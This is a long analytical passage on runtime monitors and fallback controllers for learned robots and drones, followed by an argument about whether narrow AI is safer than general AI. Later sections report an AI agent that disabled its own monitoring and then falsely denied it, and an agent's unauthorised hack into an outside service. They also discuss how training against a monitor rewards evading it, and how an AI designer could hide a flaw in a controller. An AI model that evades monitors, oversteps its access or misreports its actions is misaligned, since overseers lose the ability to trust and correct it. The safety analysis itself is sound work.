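The two machines from the control-theory examples differ greatly in warning time. With a delay of 87.5 milliseconds, the cart's swings take about 2.6 seconds to grow from 1 centimeter to 10. If the cart hits something at 10 centimeters and an alarm sounds at 2, an operator has 1.8 seconds to stop the cart by cutting the power, which is enough for someone with a hand already on the switch.

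The runaway plant with the weak actuator, pushed to 0.15, reaches 0.5 in about 1.2 seconds. It covers only a seventh of that distance in the first half of the time, and almost half of it in the last 0.2 seconds. An observer who notices the movement at 0.2 has 0.6 seconds left, but the plant's own actuator can't bring it back, because the push had already carried it past 0.14, the edge of its recoverable region. The warning time was therefore zero. In the remaining time, a person or a safety device could only catch the machine or soften the impact.

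An alarm can help if the trouble starts inside the recoverable region. Suppose the controller stops sending commands when the deviation is 0.02. The deviation passes an alarm threshold of 0.05 after 0.31 seconds and reaches the edge of the region after 0.65 seconds, which leaves a backup 0.34 seconds to take over. An expert drone pilot, who reacts in about 0.22 seconds, might just take over in time. A program that runs 50 times a second would run about 17 times in that interval.

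| Machine | Time for a deviation to grow tenfold | Commands in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with 87.5 ms of delay | 2.6 s | 130, at 50 per second |
| Runaway plant without control | 0.77 s | 38, at 50 per second |
| Most stretched plasma on TCV, without control | 1.7 ms | 17, at 10,000 per second |

Computers react quickly, but they also take time to distinguish a failure from noise. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only after three consecutive frames above a threshold, which is set to allow false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs. For one robot policy, each frame spans ten robot steps. At 50 steps a second, waiting for the second and third frames would add 0.4 seconds, which is more than the entire margin in the runaway example.

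### What the monitors measure

The simplest monitors compare a measurement, such as tilt, motor current or temperature, with a fixed limit. A temperature limit can give minutes of warning because motors heat up slowly, whereas a tilt limit on a humanoid gives a fraction of a second.

*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes a four-legged robot that learned directly on hardware, with a recovery policy that took over when the robot's height or body angles indicated a likely fall. The robot never fell while learning two ways of walking, and it fell four times while learning to balance on two legs. But in the balancing task, the recovery policy was still active 67.5 percent of the time at the end of training, so the low number of falls is mostly evidence of how well the recovery policy worked.

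Other monitors learn what normal readings look like and flag anything unfamiliar. They need no examples of failure, but what they flag is often harmless. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) tested ten versions of such a detector on a robot arm that carried boxes on a flat tray at its maximum joint speed. The box fell off in about half of the real runs, but all ten versions flagged every run, so their alarms did not distinguish the runs that failed from those that did not.

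Requiring two warning signals at once can reduce false alarms. FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are unusually uncertain. It still predicted 91 percent of failures. Raising an alarm on either signal alone gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

A third approach trains a predictor on past failures. Shangguan and colleagues built one that tracks how the box moves relative to the tray. On real runs, their most precise version detected 98.5 percent of failures, and 94.4 percent of its alarms were correct and in time. The runs covered only five types of box, so the predictor may do worse with unfamiliar loads.

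They also used the predicted risk to slow the arm down. In one run, the box would have fallen 0.86 seconds into a planned 1.2-second movement. With the speed tied to the risk, the arm delivered the box in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

### Predicting falls and crashes

*Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) tested a fall predictor on Digit, a two-legged robot that is 1.6 meters tall and weighs 48 kilograms. A neural network examined the last ten readings, taken 40 times a second, while the standing robot was pushed. In 200 simulated tests, it detected dangerous pushes after 0.42 seconds on average, 1.17 seconds before the fall, with no false alarms. Switching to a recovery controller then prevented 97 percent of the falls. The 97 percent figure matters most, because a robot can become impossible to save long before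 it counts as fallen.

In the hardware tests, experimenters pushed the robot with a pole, and a slack cable was in place to catch it. The predictor raised an alarm after four of eight sudden pushes and three of six gradual ones, and estimated that a fall was about a second away. But every alarm activated the recovery controller, so we don't know which pushes would otherwise have caused a fall or what the false-alarm rate was. The same problem affects any live test in which an alarm triggers a rescue.

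The predictor had been trained on pushes to the robot's back. When the simulated pushes came from the side, its false-alarm rate rose to 13 percent. Further training on side pushes almost eliminated the false alarms but increased the average detection time to about 0.6 seconds.

Gradual failures can also take longer to detect. In two hardware examples from *Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots* (2023), an earlier study of the same robot, the predictor took 0.4 seconds to detect a sudden push and 0.95 seconds to detect a gradual one. A slow push presumably looks like ordinary swaying at first, so detection uses up some of the extra time that a gradual failure provides.

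It is also possible to predict a loss of control without any examples of one. As a control loop approaches instability, it recovers from small disturbances more slowly, as the cart does when its delay approaches 78.5 milliseconds. Successive readings then become more alike. For a randomly disturbed system whose deviations decay at a rate λ without oscillating, the correlation between readings taken Δ seconds apart is

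e^(−λΔ)

With a reading every 10 milliseconds, the correlation between consecutive readings is 0.82 at a decay rate of 20 per second, 0.99 at 1 per second, and 1 at the edge of stability.

van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, applied this idea to the rotor speeds of four real quadcopters, whose flights included 91 losses of control. In the main tests, a drone spun at up to 2,000 degrees per second. The spin, combined with the lag of the motors, made it swing ever further in roll and pitch until it crashed. The method forecast the loss of control up to 0.9 seconds ahead.

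Some of those 0.9 seconds may come too late, because van Beers and colleagues counted control as lost only when the tilt passed 90 degrees, and a drone near the ground might be unrecoverable before then. The study also excludes collisions and sudden hardware faults, which don't involve a gradual approach to instability. The tests did not involve learned controllers, but the instability came from delay, which can destabilize a learned controller too.

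### When a correct alarm is useless

Researchers often score failure detectors on recorded runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a warning at any point in a failed run as a correct detection, even if it comes too late to prevent the failure, but it also reports detection times.

Shangguan and colleagues used a stricter test. For each failed run on the real arm, they replayed the movement with the emergency stop triggered at different times to find the last moment at which stopping still kept the box on the tray. They counted any later alarm as an error. The correct alarms came, on average, 93 percent of the way to that moment. If the last useful moment is 0.7 seconds into the movement, such an alarm leaves about 50 milliseconds, which is enough for an automatic stop but not for a person to react.

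The time available also depends on what the robot can do after the alarm. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved simulated robot-arm runs at many points and tried different responses from each. For one policy, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which continuing had a good chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery movement as a second option raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither response would have had a good chance, however early the alarm came.

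They also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford if an alarm stops the run and starts it again. In simplified form, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is

f = p/(1 − p) × S/C

where p is the share of runs that fail, S is the average saving from an early stop in a failing run, and C is the cost of interrupting a good run. Under their assumptions, even a detector that recognized every failure immediately could afford a false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 percent.

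Their failures only wasted time, however, because the simulated robot kept trying until the run timed out. A fall that breaks a robot does far more harm. If one run in 100 fails and preventing a failure is worth ten false alarms, a false-alarm rate of up to about 10 percent is acceptable. But even at 5 percent, with no missed failures, about five of every six alarms would be false, and operators may start to ignore them.

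### Handing over to a simpler controller

When no person can react fast enough, a fallback controller can take over automatically. In one common version, the Simplex architecture, a monitor keeps checking whether the fallback controller could still recover from the current state, and it must hand over control before recovery becomes impossible.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built this for a real pendulum that balances upright on a rotating arm. A small neural network, trained in simulation, kept the pendulum balanced. The monitor combined the angles and speeds into an index,

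I = xᵀPx

where x lists the angles and speeds, and the matrix P describes an estimate of the recoverable region. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated region. The fallback controller takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network regains control only when it drops below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. In one recorded test, a strong push led the network toward instability, and the fallback controller restored the balance.

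This protection depends on how accurately the recoverable region is estimated. Nesti and colleagues varied the parameters of their simulated model by 5 percent and found no unrecoverable states on the edge of the estimated region. A motor 30 percent weaker than expected, as in the runaway example, would be far outside the range they tested.

The monitor also has to look far enough ahead. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested this on a wheeled robot that had to stay within a meter of its path. They injected steering faults, and the monitor handed over if its prediction put the robot outside the region from which a fallback could recover. In an idealized simulation, looking 0.05 seconds ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. The real robot, following circular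 paths, needed much more:

| How far the monitor looked ahead | Takeovers by the fallback | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The monitor thus had its own sim-to-real gap. Effects its model left out, such as wheel slip, used up the time it was supposed to provide. A longer look-ahead is safer but takes control away from the learned controller earlier. Jäger and colleagues then used a 0.6-second look-ahead to supervise a controller trained on demonstrations, and the robot stayed within about 0.4 meters of its path in the parts of the drives they analyzed.

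A related system, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), has flown on a modified F-16 fighter jet. It repeatedly simulates a backup maneuver, such as a return to level flight, and checks whether the jet could complete it without breaking any limit. As the margin shrinks, the system gradually blends the backup maneuver into the pilot's commands. It enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and position in all 14 test scenarios, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The flights show that automatic takeover can work on a fast aircraft whose behavior engineers know well. Because the system was supervising a human, they don't show how it would perform with a failing neural network.

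### Machines that can't be switched off

A fallback controller needs a safe state to bring the machine to. An operator can safely switch off a cart on a rail or a hydraulic hammer, but a standing humanoid collapses without power, and a flying drone falls.

Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (2026) describes an emergency procedure in which the humanoid first moves into a neutral standing position, and people can then attach it to a harness and turn it off. This position is safe only while the robot has power and its sensors and balance controller work. Moving into it can also be dangerous if the robot is holding something or people are close by.

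In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to estimate whether a Unitree G1 could make an emergency stop from its current state without falling or hitting anything. They recorded states from the real robot and simulated stopping from each one. On five real runs held out of training, the monitor correctly classified 94.1 percent of the unsafe states and 70.0 percent of the safe ones. If about 35 percent of states are unsafe, as in the training data, more than a third of the monitor's warnings would be false.

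The monitor also depends on the simulator. When Sun and colleagues increased the simulated friction beyond the training range, the share of unsafe states the monitor recognized fell from 88.8 to 74.7 percent, because the robot could now trip over its own feet as it stopped. In the standard simulated tests, most unsafe stops involved the upper body hitting something while the legs stayed still, so those tests are weaker evidence about balance.

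With a stricter threshold, the monitor recognized over 99 percent of unsafe states in simulation but misclassified 38 percent of safe ones. Sun and colleagues overstate this result when they argue that the monitor can meet the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial safety level. A simulation result is not enough for that rating, which has to cover the whole stopping system, including the sensors, the motors and the fallback controller.

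If the robot can't stop safely, it can still try to fall in a less damaging way. The rigid robot in the earlier ankle example, with limp ankles and its center of mass 0.65 meters above them, reaches the floor about 0.4 seconds after it has tipped 20 degrees. A head 1.2 meters above the ankles would hit the floor at about 6.6 meters per second. A controller that sends 50 commands a second can send about 20 in those 0.4 seconds to bend the knees, turn the body or put out an arm.

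Researchers have trained robots to protect their heads as they fall and to catch themselves on a wall. In Yang's experiments, the robot learned to put its lifted legs down and outward when it began to fall. All of these responses need power. In the Digit tests, the experimenters cut the motor power once the robot had fallen and relied on the cable to limit the damage.

ISO, the international standards organization, is still developing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. The document was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO's listing, and had reached committee review by mid-2026. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, describes a three-year timeline from July 2025, which points to completion in 2028. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* lists a planned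 European version, which entered development in January 2026.

The draft covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid performing at a public trade show. It also leaves out flying robots, household robots and robots whose speed and direction a person controls continuously. A second part will deal with how companies integrate the robots it covers into particular applications. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the use of key safety standards in research lags behind the technology.

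### Failures that no alarm shows

A working monitor can still miss a failure if it measures the wrong thing. A tilt alarm would not have gone off while Neuroflight's motors overheated, because the drone was flying normally. Similarly, a monitor that uses the same drifting position estimate as the controller will receive a reading of zero error while the robot wanders.

The controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, cut the tips off a quadcopter's propellers in stages and made 247 flights with 0, 10 or 15 percent damage. At 10 percent, the drone still followed its course almost as well as an undamaged one, so an operator who watched only the flight path would have had little reason to land. At 15 percent, it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions, and at about 30 percent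 it did so consistently.

Successive rotor speed readings became more alike as the damage increased, which is the same sign of approaching instability that van Beers and colleagues later used for their forecasts. A measurement of this similarity from a flight with 10 percent damage had only a 59 percent chance of exceeding one from an undamaged flight (50 percent would be pure chance). With 15 percent damage, the chance was 76 percent. A monitor would therefore need many measurements to detect the early damage reliably. The measure also can't show how close the drone is to losing control, and it needs a healthy drone for comparison.

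Some faults, like the weak actuator in the runaway example, have no detectable effect in normal operation. An engineer could find that fault only by securing the machine, commanding full effort and measuring the force.

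## What the record implies for narrow AI as a safer substitute

Some writers on AI risk want companies to build narrow AI, which does one kind of task, instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the intellectual work that people do. Part of their argument is about how the two would fail, but they do not go so far as to claim in print that narrow AI fails safely and visibly.

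### What the advocates claim

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a large collection of task-focused AI services could provide everything people want from a single general agent. A driving system, a translator and a design tool would be separate products, and other services would develop new ones. His safety argument is mostly about engineering. Developers can test each component separately, without worrying that it has goals of its own and "potential incentives for deception". They can also reuse components that have worked before and have independent systems check a proposed design. But he devotes a chapter to the "ample risks" of AI services, such as misuse, addictive products and services that behave like an agent when they interact. He also writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

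Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants governments to prevent that combination. Companies would instead build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. He describes the dangers of Tool AI as "risks we can govern", unlike the threat he sees in AGI, but he doesn't say that tools are safe. In the chapter "Engineering the future", he compares a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. He answers the question of whether people can manage powerful tools with "a clear...maybe", and warns that narrow systems may have weaknesses in unusual situations because they are narrow.

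A learned flight controller falls outside the safest of Aguirre's categories because it has two of his three properties, autonomy and intelligence. It acts without human approval hundreds of times a second, and his essay lists drone racing among the tasks at which AI is already superhuman. He expects systems with two of the properties to carry more risk and need "major efforts to manage".

Yampolskiy makes the most direct comparison between narrow AI and superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) rates the safety failures of narrow AI as "moderate", like those in cybersecurity, but says one failure of a superintelligent system could be a catastrophe "without a chance for recovery". Yampolskiy (2019) repeats the comparison in a journal version and expects AI failures in general to become more frequent and more serious.

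These arguments are about how far the harm can spread, whether people can recover from it and how well engineers can test the system. None of them depends on narrow AI failing gradually. Someone who wants to argue that narrow engineering AI is a safer substitute *because* it fails safely and visibly needs five premises:

1. **Containment.** A narrow controller's failures harm only its plant and the immediate surroundings.
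2. **Visibility.** The failures show in a signal that somebody or something is watching, before they do serious harm.
3. **Stopping.** A person or a program can then stop the plant.
4. **Repair.** Engineers can find and fix the cause before the controller is in wide use.
5. **Contrast.** General AI lacks at least one of these properties.

### Visibility depends on the plant and the signal

Some learned controllers do fail visibly. On the DIII-D tokamak, errors grew when the plasma was hotter than in training and disappeared after operators switched off the heating. A humanoid carrying a heavy backpack drifted further off course as the load increased. An ammeter would have shown Neuroflight's overheating while the drone still flew well.

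Other failures came without useful warning. The dancing humanoid fell as soon as it performed on foam. In the control-theory example, the plant with a weak actuator behaved normally until a push took it past the point of recovery. Waymo's taxis entered closed freeway lanes while apparently steering and braking as usual.

A defender of the premise can reply that engineers can add better instruments, and this often works. A neural network predicted a simulated humanoid's falls more than a second ahead, and rotor speeds gave up to 0.9 seconds' warning of some losses of control in real quadcopters. Engineers can also move in small steps toward the point where a controller abruptly fails. But they have to choose the instruments before they know what will go wrong, and conditions outside the laboratory may worsen all at once.

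Limiting a controller to one task doesn't ensure that people will see a failure coming, because the warning time depends mainly on how quickly the machine it controls becomes unstable. Learned controllers may even be most attractive where the warning time is shortest. Drexler expects competition to push people to hand over decisions in which speed is critical, such as controlling vehicles and launching defensive missiles, and people will be least able to intervene in those tasks.

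The premise is therefore reasonable for a particular combination of machine, fault and signal. An engineer can show that a particular robot arm's motors heat up over ten minutes and that a thermal cutoff stops them in time. That result is not evidence about a drone, even if the same training program produced both controllers.

### Stopping requires a safe state

An operator can safely switch off a hydraulic hammer, but not a standing humanoid or a flying drone.

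Keep The Future Human proposes mathematical proofs that an AI system has certain properties, such as that a human can shut it down. Such a proof would deal with much of the danger from the hammer, but shutting down a drone fifty meters up would make it fall.

Designers can often create a safe state for a machine that doesn't have one. The automatic takeovers on the balancing pendulum and the F-16 worked this way, and a large drone could carry a parachute.

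Protective measures can also interfere, as the preset minimum on DIII-D's heating beams did before one disruption. So people can stop a narrow system only if the plant has a safe state and something can bring it there within the warning time.

### One controller on thousands of machines

Containment is better founded than visibility because it comes from how engineers have connected the controller. A drone controller whose only outputs are four motor commands can crash the drone, but it can't send an email or copy itself to another computer. An engineer can estimate the worst case from the machine's mass, speed and surroundings. A one-kilogram drone at 100 kilometers per hour has about 390 joules of kinetic energy, which a net can absorb. A two-tonne car at the same speed has 2,000 times as much. These limits are the same for gradual and abrupt failures.

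But they apply to one machine, and a company can install the same controller on thousands. Suppose a company flies 10,000 delivery drones, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing on any given day. If the crashes are independent, about one drone crashes per day, and ten or more crash on the same day about once in 25,000 years. Now suppose the drones share a flaw that makes them all crash under a rare condition that occurs one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The average is still one crash per day, but all 10,000 drones crash on the same day.

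Drexler sees an advantage in large fleets. Machines can pool their experience, so a fleet of N gathers it N times as fast as one machine. Developers can test an update before release and correct rare errors as they appear. He argues that if they promptly correct the cause of each new error, a given machine has at most a 1/N chance of encountering it. In the ideal case, one drone out of 10,000 crashes and the others receive the fix.

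The value of pooled experience depends on how promptly the company repairs the fault. Suppose that each drone in a fleet of 10,000 encounters the dangerous condition at random, once in 1,000 days on average. About ten drones then crash each day, and if the repair takes 30 days, the company loses about 300, or 3 percent of the fleet. Waymo reported 11 entries into closed freeway lanes when it recalled 4,488 cars. If those entries had a common cause, Drexler's ideal would have allowed only one. And if the condition reaches every machine at once, as a faulty update might, pooled experience comes too late to protect any of them.

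Operators can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it in stages. If they first install it on 100 drones, a flaw that appears immediately destroys at most 100. But a flaw that appears only on very cold nights could pass a summer trial and reach the whole fleet.

Infrastructure raises a different problem because many people depend on a single plant. When a controller shuts down a regional power grid, the failure is within its plant, but hospitals and water pumps outside it lose electricity. Harm outside the plant may also be missing from the controller's score, as when queues from the simulated expressway spilled into surface streets. An operator can reduce the risk by dividing the system among different controllers or limiting how much each one manages. The size of the worst failure then depends on both those decisions and how narrow each controller is.

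### How much testing repair requires

Engineers have fixed many of these failures, including the pressure-related errors on DIII-D and the problems that made most Neuroflight networks uncontrollable. But Waymo's first recall didn't stop its cars from entering closed lanes, and later versions of the dancing humanoid still fell on foam.

Knowing that a repair has worked takes a lot of evidence. For systems that act autonomously, Keep The Future Human asks for guarantees, each consisting of a probability and "a reason to believe that number". For a controller that has never failed in n independent trials, a common rule puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about

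3/n

with 95 percent confidence. Showing that a drone crashes on fewer than one flight in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 flights without a crash. The learned controller on EXL-50U kept the plasma stable in more than ten discharges, which is compatible with a failure rate of almost one in four. (For so few trials, the exact calculation gives a slightly lower limit than the rule.)

Waymo has far better numbers, with two single-vehicle injury crashes in 271 million miles. But it collected them by running a large commercial service, so they aren't evidence that engineers find the causes of failures before wide use. Simulators can supply millions of trials beforehand, but any guarantee then depends on the simulator's accuracy. One dance controller that succeeded in at least 97 percent of simulated runs fell within ten seconds on the real robot.

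Some plants also offer few chances to learn from failure. Only one ITER exists, so N in Drexler's formula is 1, and the upper bound on the machine's chance of meeting each error is 100 percent. Researchers can practice on smaller tokamaks first or, as one group proposes for SPARC, check a learned policy's shutdown plans in advance. These methods let them fix problems before a failure, but only problems that the smaller machines or the simulators share with the large one.

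Fixing a narrow system's failures can also make it less narrow. Keep The Future Human notes in a footnote that driving is nominally a narrow task, but making it reliable enough takes extensive knowledge of the world. To recognize a police traffic break, a car has to interpret what people on the road are doing as well as where the lanes are. Aguirre replies, correctly, that many designs lie between totally narrow and fully general, but each step toward generality weakens the assurance that narrowness provided.

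### Accidental and deliberate concealment

General AI doesn't do worse than narrow AI on every premise. Operators can switch off a language model in a data center without anything falling over, which they can't do with a humanoid. But a general system with internet access is harder to contain than a controller with four motor outputs, which has no way to hack into another company. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models carried out a "self-directed hack" into Hugging Face earlier that year.

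Narrow and general AI systems may differ most in how they can hide a failure. Controllers in a closed loop often hide faults by accident. For example, a controller may keep a damaged drone level because its training rewarded keeping the tilt error small, and it would do the same if nobody were measuring the tilt. If an engineer adds a second instrument, such as a log of the motor commands, the controller won't respond by hiding the fault from that one too.

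Deliberate concealment requires information about the monitor, a way to disable it or mislead the people who rely on it, and goals or training that favor concealment. A network that receives gyroscope readings and produces motor commands has no information about who is monitoring the drone.

Training could create an intermediate case. If the training program subtracts points whenever a monitor raises an alarm, it reinforces any behavior that avoids the alarm, including behavior that fails in a way the monitor can't detect. This can happen even if the network has no concept of a monitor. Engineers can reduce the risk by leaving at least one monitor out of training and using it only afterward.

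A general agent that writes software may be able to read the monitoring code, edit it and describe its work to a person. ABC News reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a monitor and then falsely told the user that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agent did this because it followed instructions too eagerly or because it tended to evade monitoring.

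A clearer instruction or a second monitor should help if the agent was only copying a design too faithfully, but if it tends to evade monitoring, it may evade the second monitor too. OpenAI discovered the concealment in this case, but nobody knows how many cases companies haven't discovered.

The record supports a limited version of the contrast between narrow controllers and general agents. Both can fail without engineers noticing. Engineers can usually treat such a failure in a narrow controller as a measurement problem, but with a general agent they also have to consider that the system may be undermining the measurement.

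### Why a sudden but bounded failure may be preferable

The case for narrow AI as a safer substitute can hold even if failures give no visible warning, because containment doesn't depend on it. A net, a foam floor or an empty test site limits the damage however suddenly the controller fails.

A simple calculation shows how much containment can be worth. The average loss per failure is

m × L

where m is the share of failures that nobody stops in time and L is the loss from each of those. Suppose that a narrow controller always fails without warning, so m is 1, and each failure destroys a machine worth $10 million. A general system fails equally often, and a monitor catches most of its failures, but each one it misses costs $10 trillion. The general system has the lower average loss only if its monitor misses fewer than one failure in a million. The most precise predictor for the robot arm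 that carried boxes missed 1.5 percent. With that miss rate, the general system would lose $150 billion per failure on average.

Bounded failures are also preferable because people can recover from them. After a controller destroys one machine, engineers can read the logs, change the training and try again. Yampolskiy worries that nobody may get a second attempt with a superintelligent system. A long series of small, sudden accidents can make a technology safer, as long as people investigate them and none is too large to recover from.

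I chose the $10 trillion figure only for illustration, and evidence from drones and plasmas can't show how bad a general system's worst failure would be. Aguirre and Yampolskiy argue separately about how severe it could be. If some general system's worst failure would cost no more than a broken machine, that system has no disadvantage in this calculation, and good monitoring could make it the better choice.

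The argument also requires that the narrow system's loss actually be bounded. For a fleet with a shared flaw, L is the total loss from all the machines, and for a power grid it includes the losses of everyone who depends on the electricity. A bounded failure can still kill people, and a drone that flips above a crowd is just as dangerous when its controller can do nothing but fly. The argument therefore favors narrow AI most clearly where engineers have limited both how many machines can fail together and how much harm each one can do.

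### When general AI designs the narrow controller

Engineers increasingly combine narrow and general AI, which the argument so far has treated as alternatives. A general system designs the controller, and a narrow program runs the machine. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) describes Praxist, a system of AI agents that conducts long engineering projects. In each round, agents write and test several designs in parallel, an external program scores the results, and other agents decide which findings the next round should build on.

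Praxist designed a magnetic controller for a simulated tokamak modeled on MAST-U, a British device. The controller adjusted 12 coil voltages every half millisecond. Without control, a vertical displacement of the plasma doubled in about 1.5 milliseconds. The test consisted of 15 runs of up to 100 steps (50 milliseconds) each. A run ended early if the plasma touched the wall or broke another physical limit.

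| Controller (simulation) | Steps survived, of 1,500 | Runs completed, of 15 | Average length of the runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset voltages, no feedback | 1,039 | 4 | 29 ms |
| Reconstruction of a conventional controller | 1,222 | 11 | 15 ms |
| Designed by Praxist | 1,264 | 10 | 26 ms |

(The last column follows from the other two.)

Praxist's controller survived the most steps in total. The conventional one completed one more run but failed earlier in the runs it didn't complete. Neither tracked its targets accurately enough to meet the benchmark's standard. Both received the plasma's true state from the simulator, without sensor noise, so the test can't show that either would work on a real tokamak. Li and colleagues add that their version of the conventional controller used several settings from Praxist's design.

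The design is more encouraging for safety than the score. Praxist produced a short control law of the same type as the conventional one, responding to errors and their rates of change. An engineer can read such a law and calculate its stability margins for small deviations, which is much harder with a large neural network. In this case, a general system produced a controller that is narrower and easier to inspect than many learned ones.

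People still have to test the designer's explanations. An early comparison suggested that a set of signs, which set the direction in which certain coils respond, was important to the controller. A later test randomly flipped half of the signs and left everything else unchanged. The controller lasted 297 steps instead of 298, so those signs were not essential.

A second project shows that a general designer can have the same problem as Neuroflight. Praxist wrote a landing controller for a simulated rocket, again without a neural network, and it landed successfully in all 12,288 test runs. The program Praxist started from had succeeded in 4 percent. But the new controller moved the engine nozzle about 80 percent more, which could increase wear on a real rocket. In another 122,880 runs it failed twice, and one successful landing from the hardest starting conditions finished with 2.9 percent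 of its fuel, less than a percentage point above the minimum. The simulation gave the controller perfect measurements and stopped scoring when the first leg touched the ground, so it could not show whether the rocket would then tip over.

Drexler expects the development process to discourage unwanted behavior, because anything a system does beyond its task makes it less efficient. But the process discourages only the inefficiencies that the score measures. Neuroflight's wasteful switching persisted through training because the simulator left out current and temperature. A general system that designs controllers will also preserve such flaws if its evaluator doesn't measure them.

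A general AI system that designs a controller might also hide a flaw in it deliberately. A person could find the flaw in a control law of a few lines, but probably not in a network with millions of weights. This is a reason to ask general systems for simple controllers where these work well enough, and to have someone other than the designer run the final tests.

Using general AI to design narrow controllers changes what we would lose and what we would prevent by banning it. If general systems design the controllers, using narrow machines everywhere doesn't remove the risks of general AI, because companies still have to build and run it. It does keep the general system out of the fast control loop. A plasma controller has half a millisecond to choose its next command, while engineers can take months to examine its design and can reject it without damaging anything. Drexler similarly distinguishes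 fast tactical decisions, which people may hand over to AI, from slower strategic ones, which they can keep.

That separation lasts only as long as people keep reviewing the updates. A company could let a general system write updates and send them straight to its fleet, perhaps to repair faults faster. Each drone would still run a narrow controller, but one bad update could reach all of them before anyone had read it.
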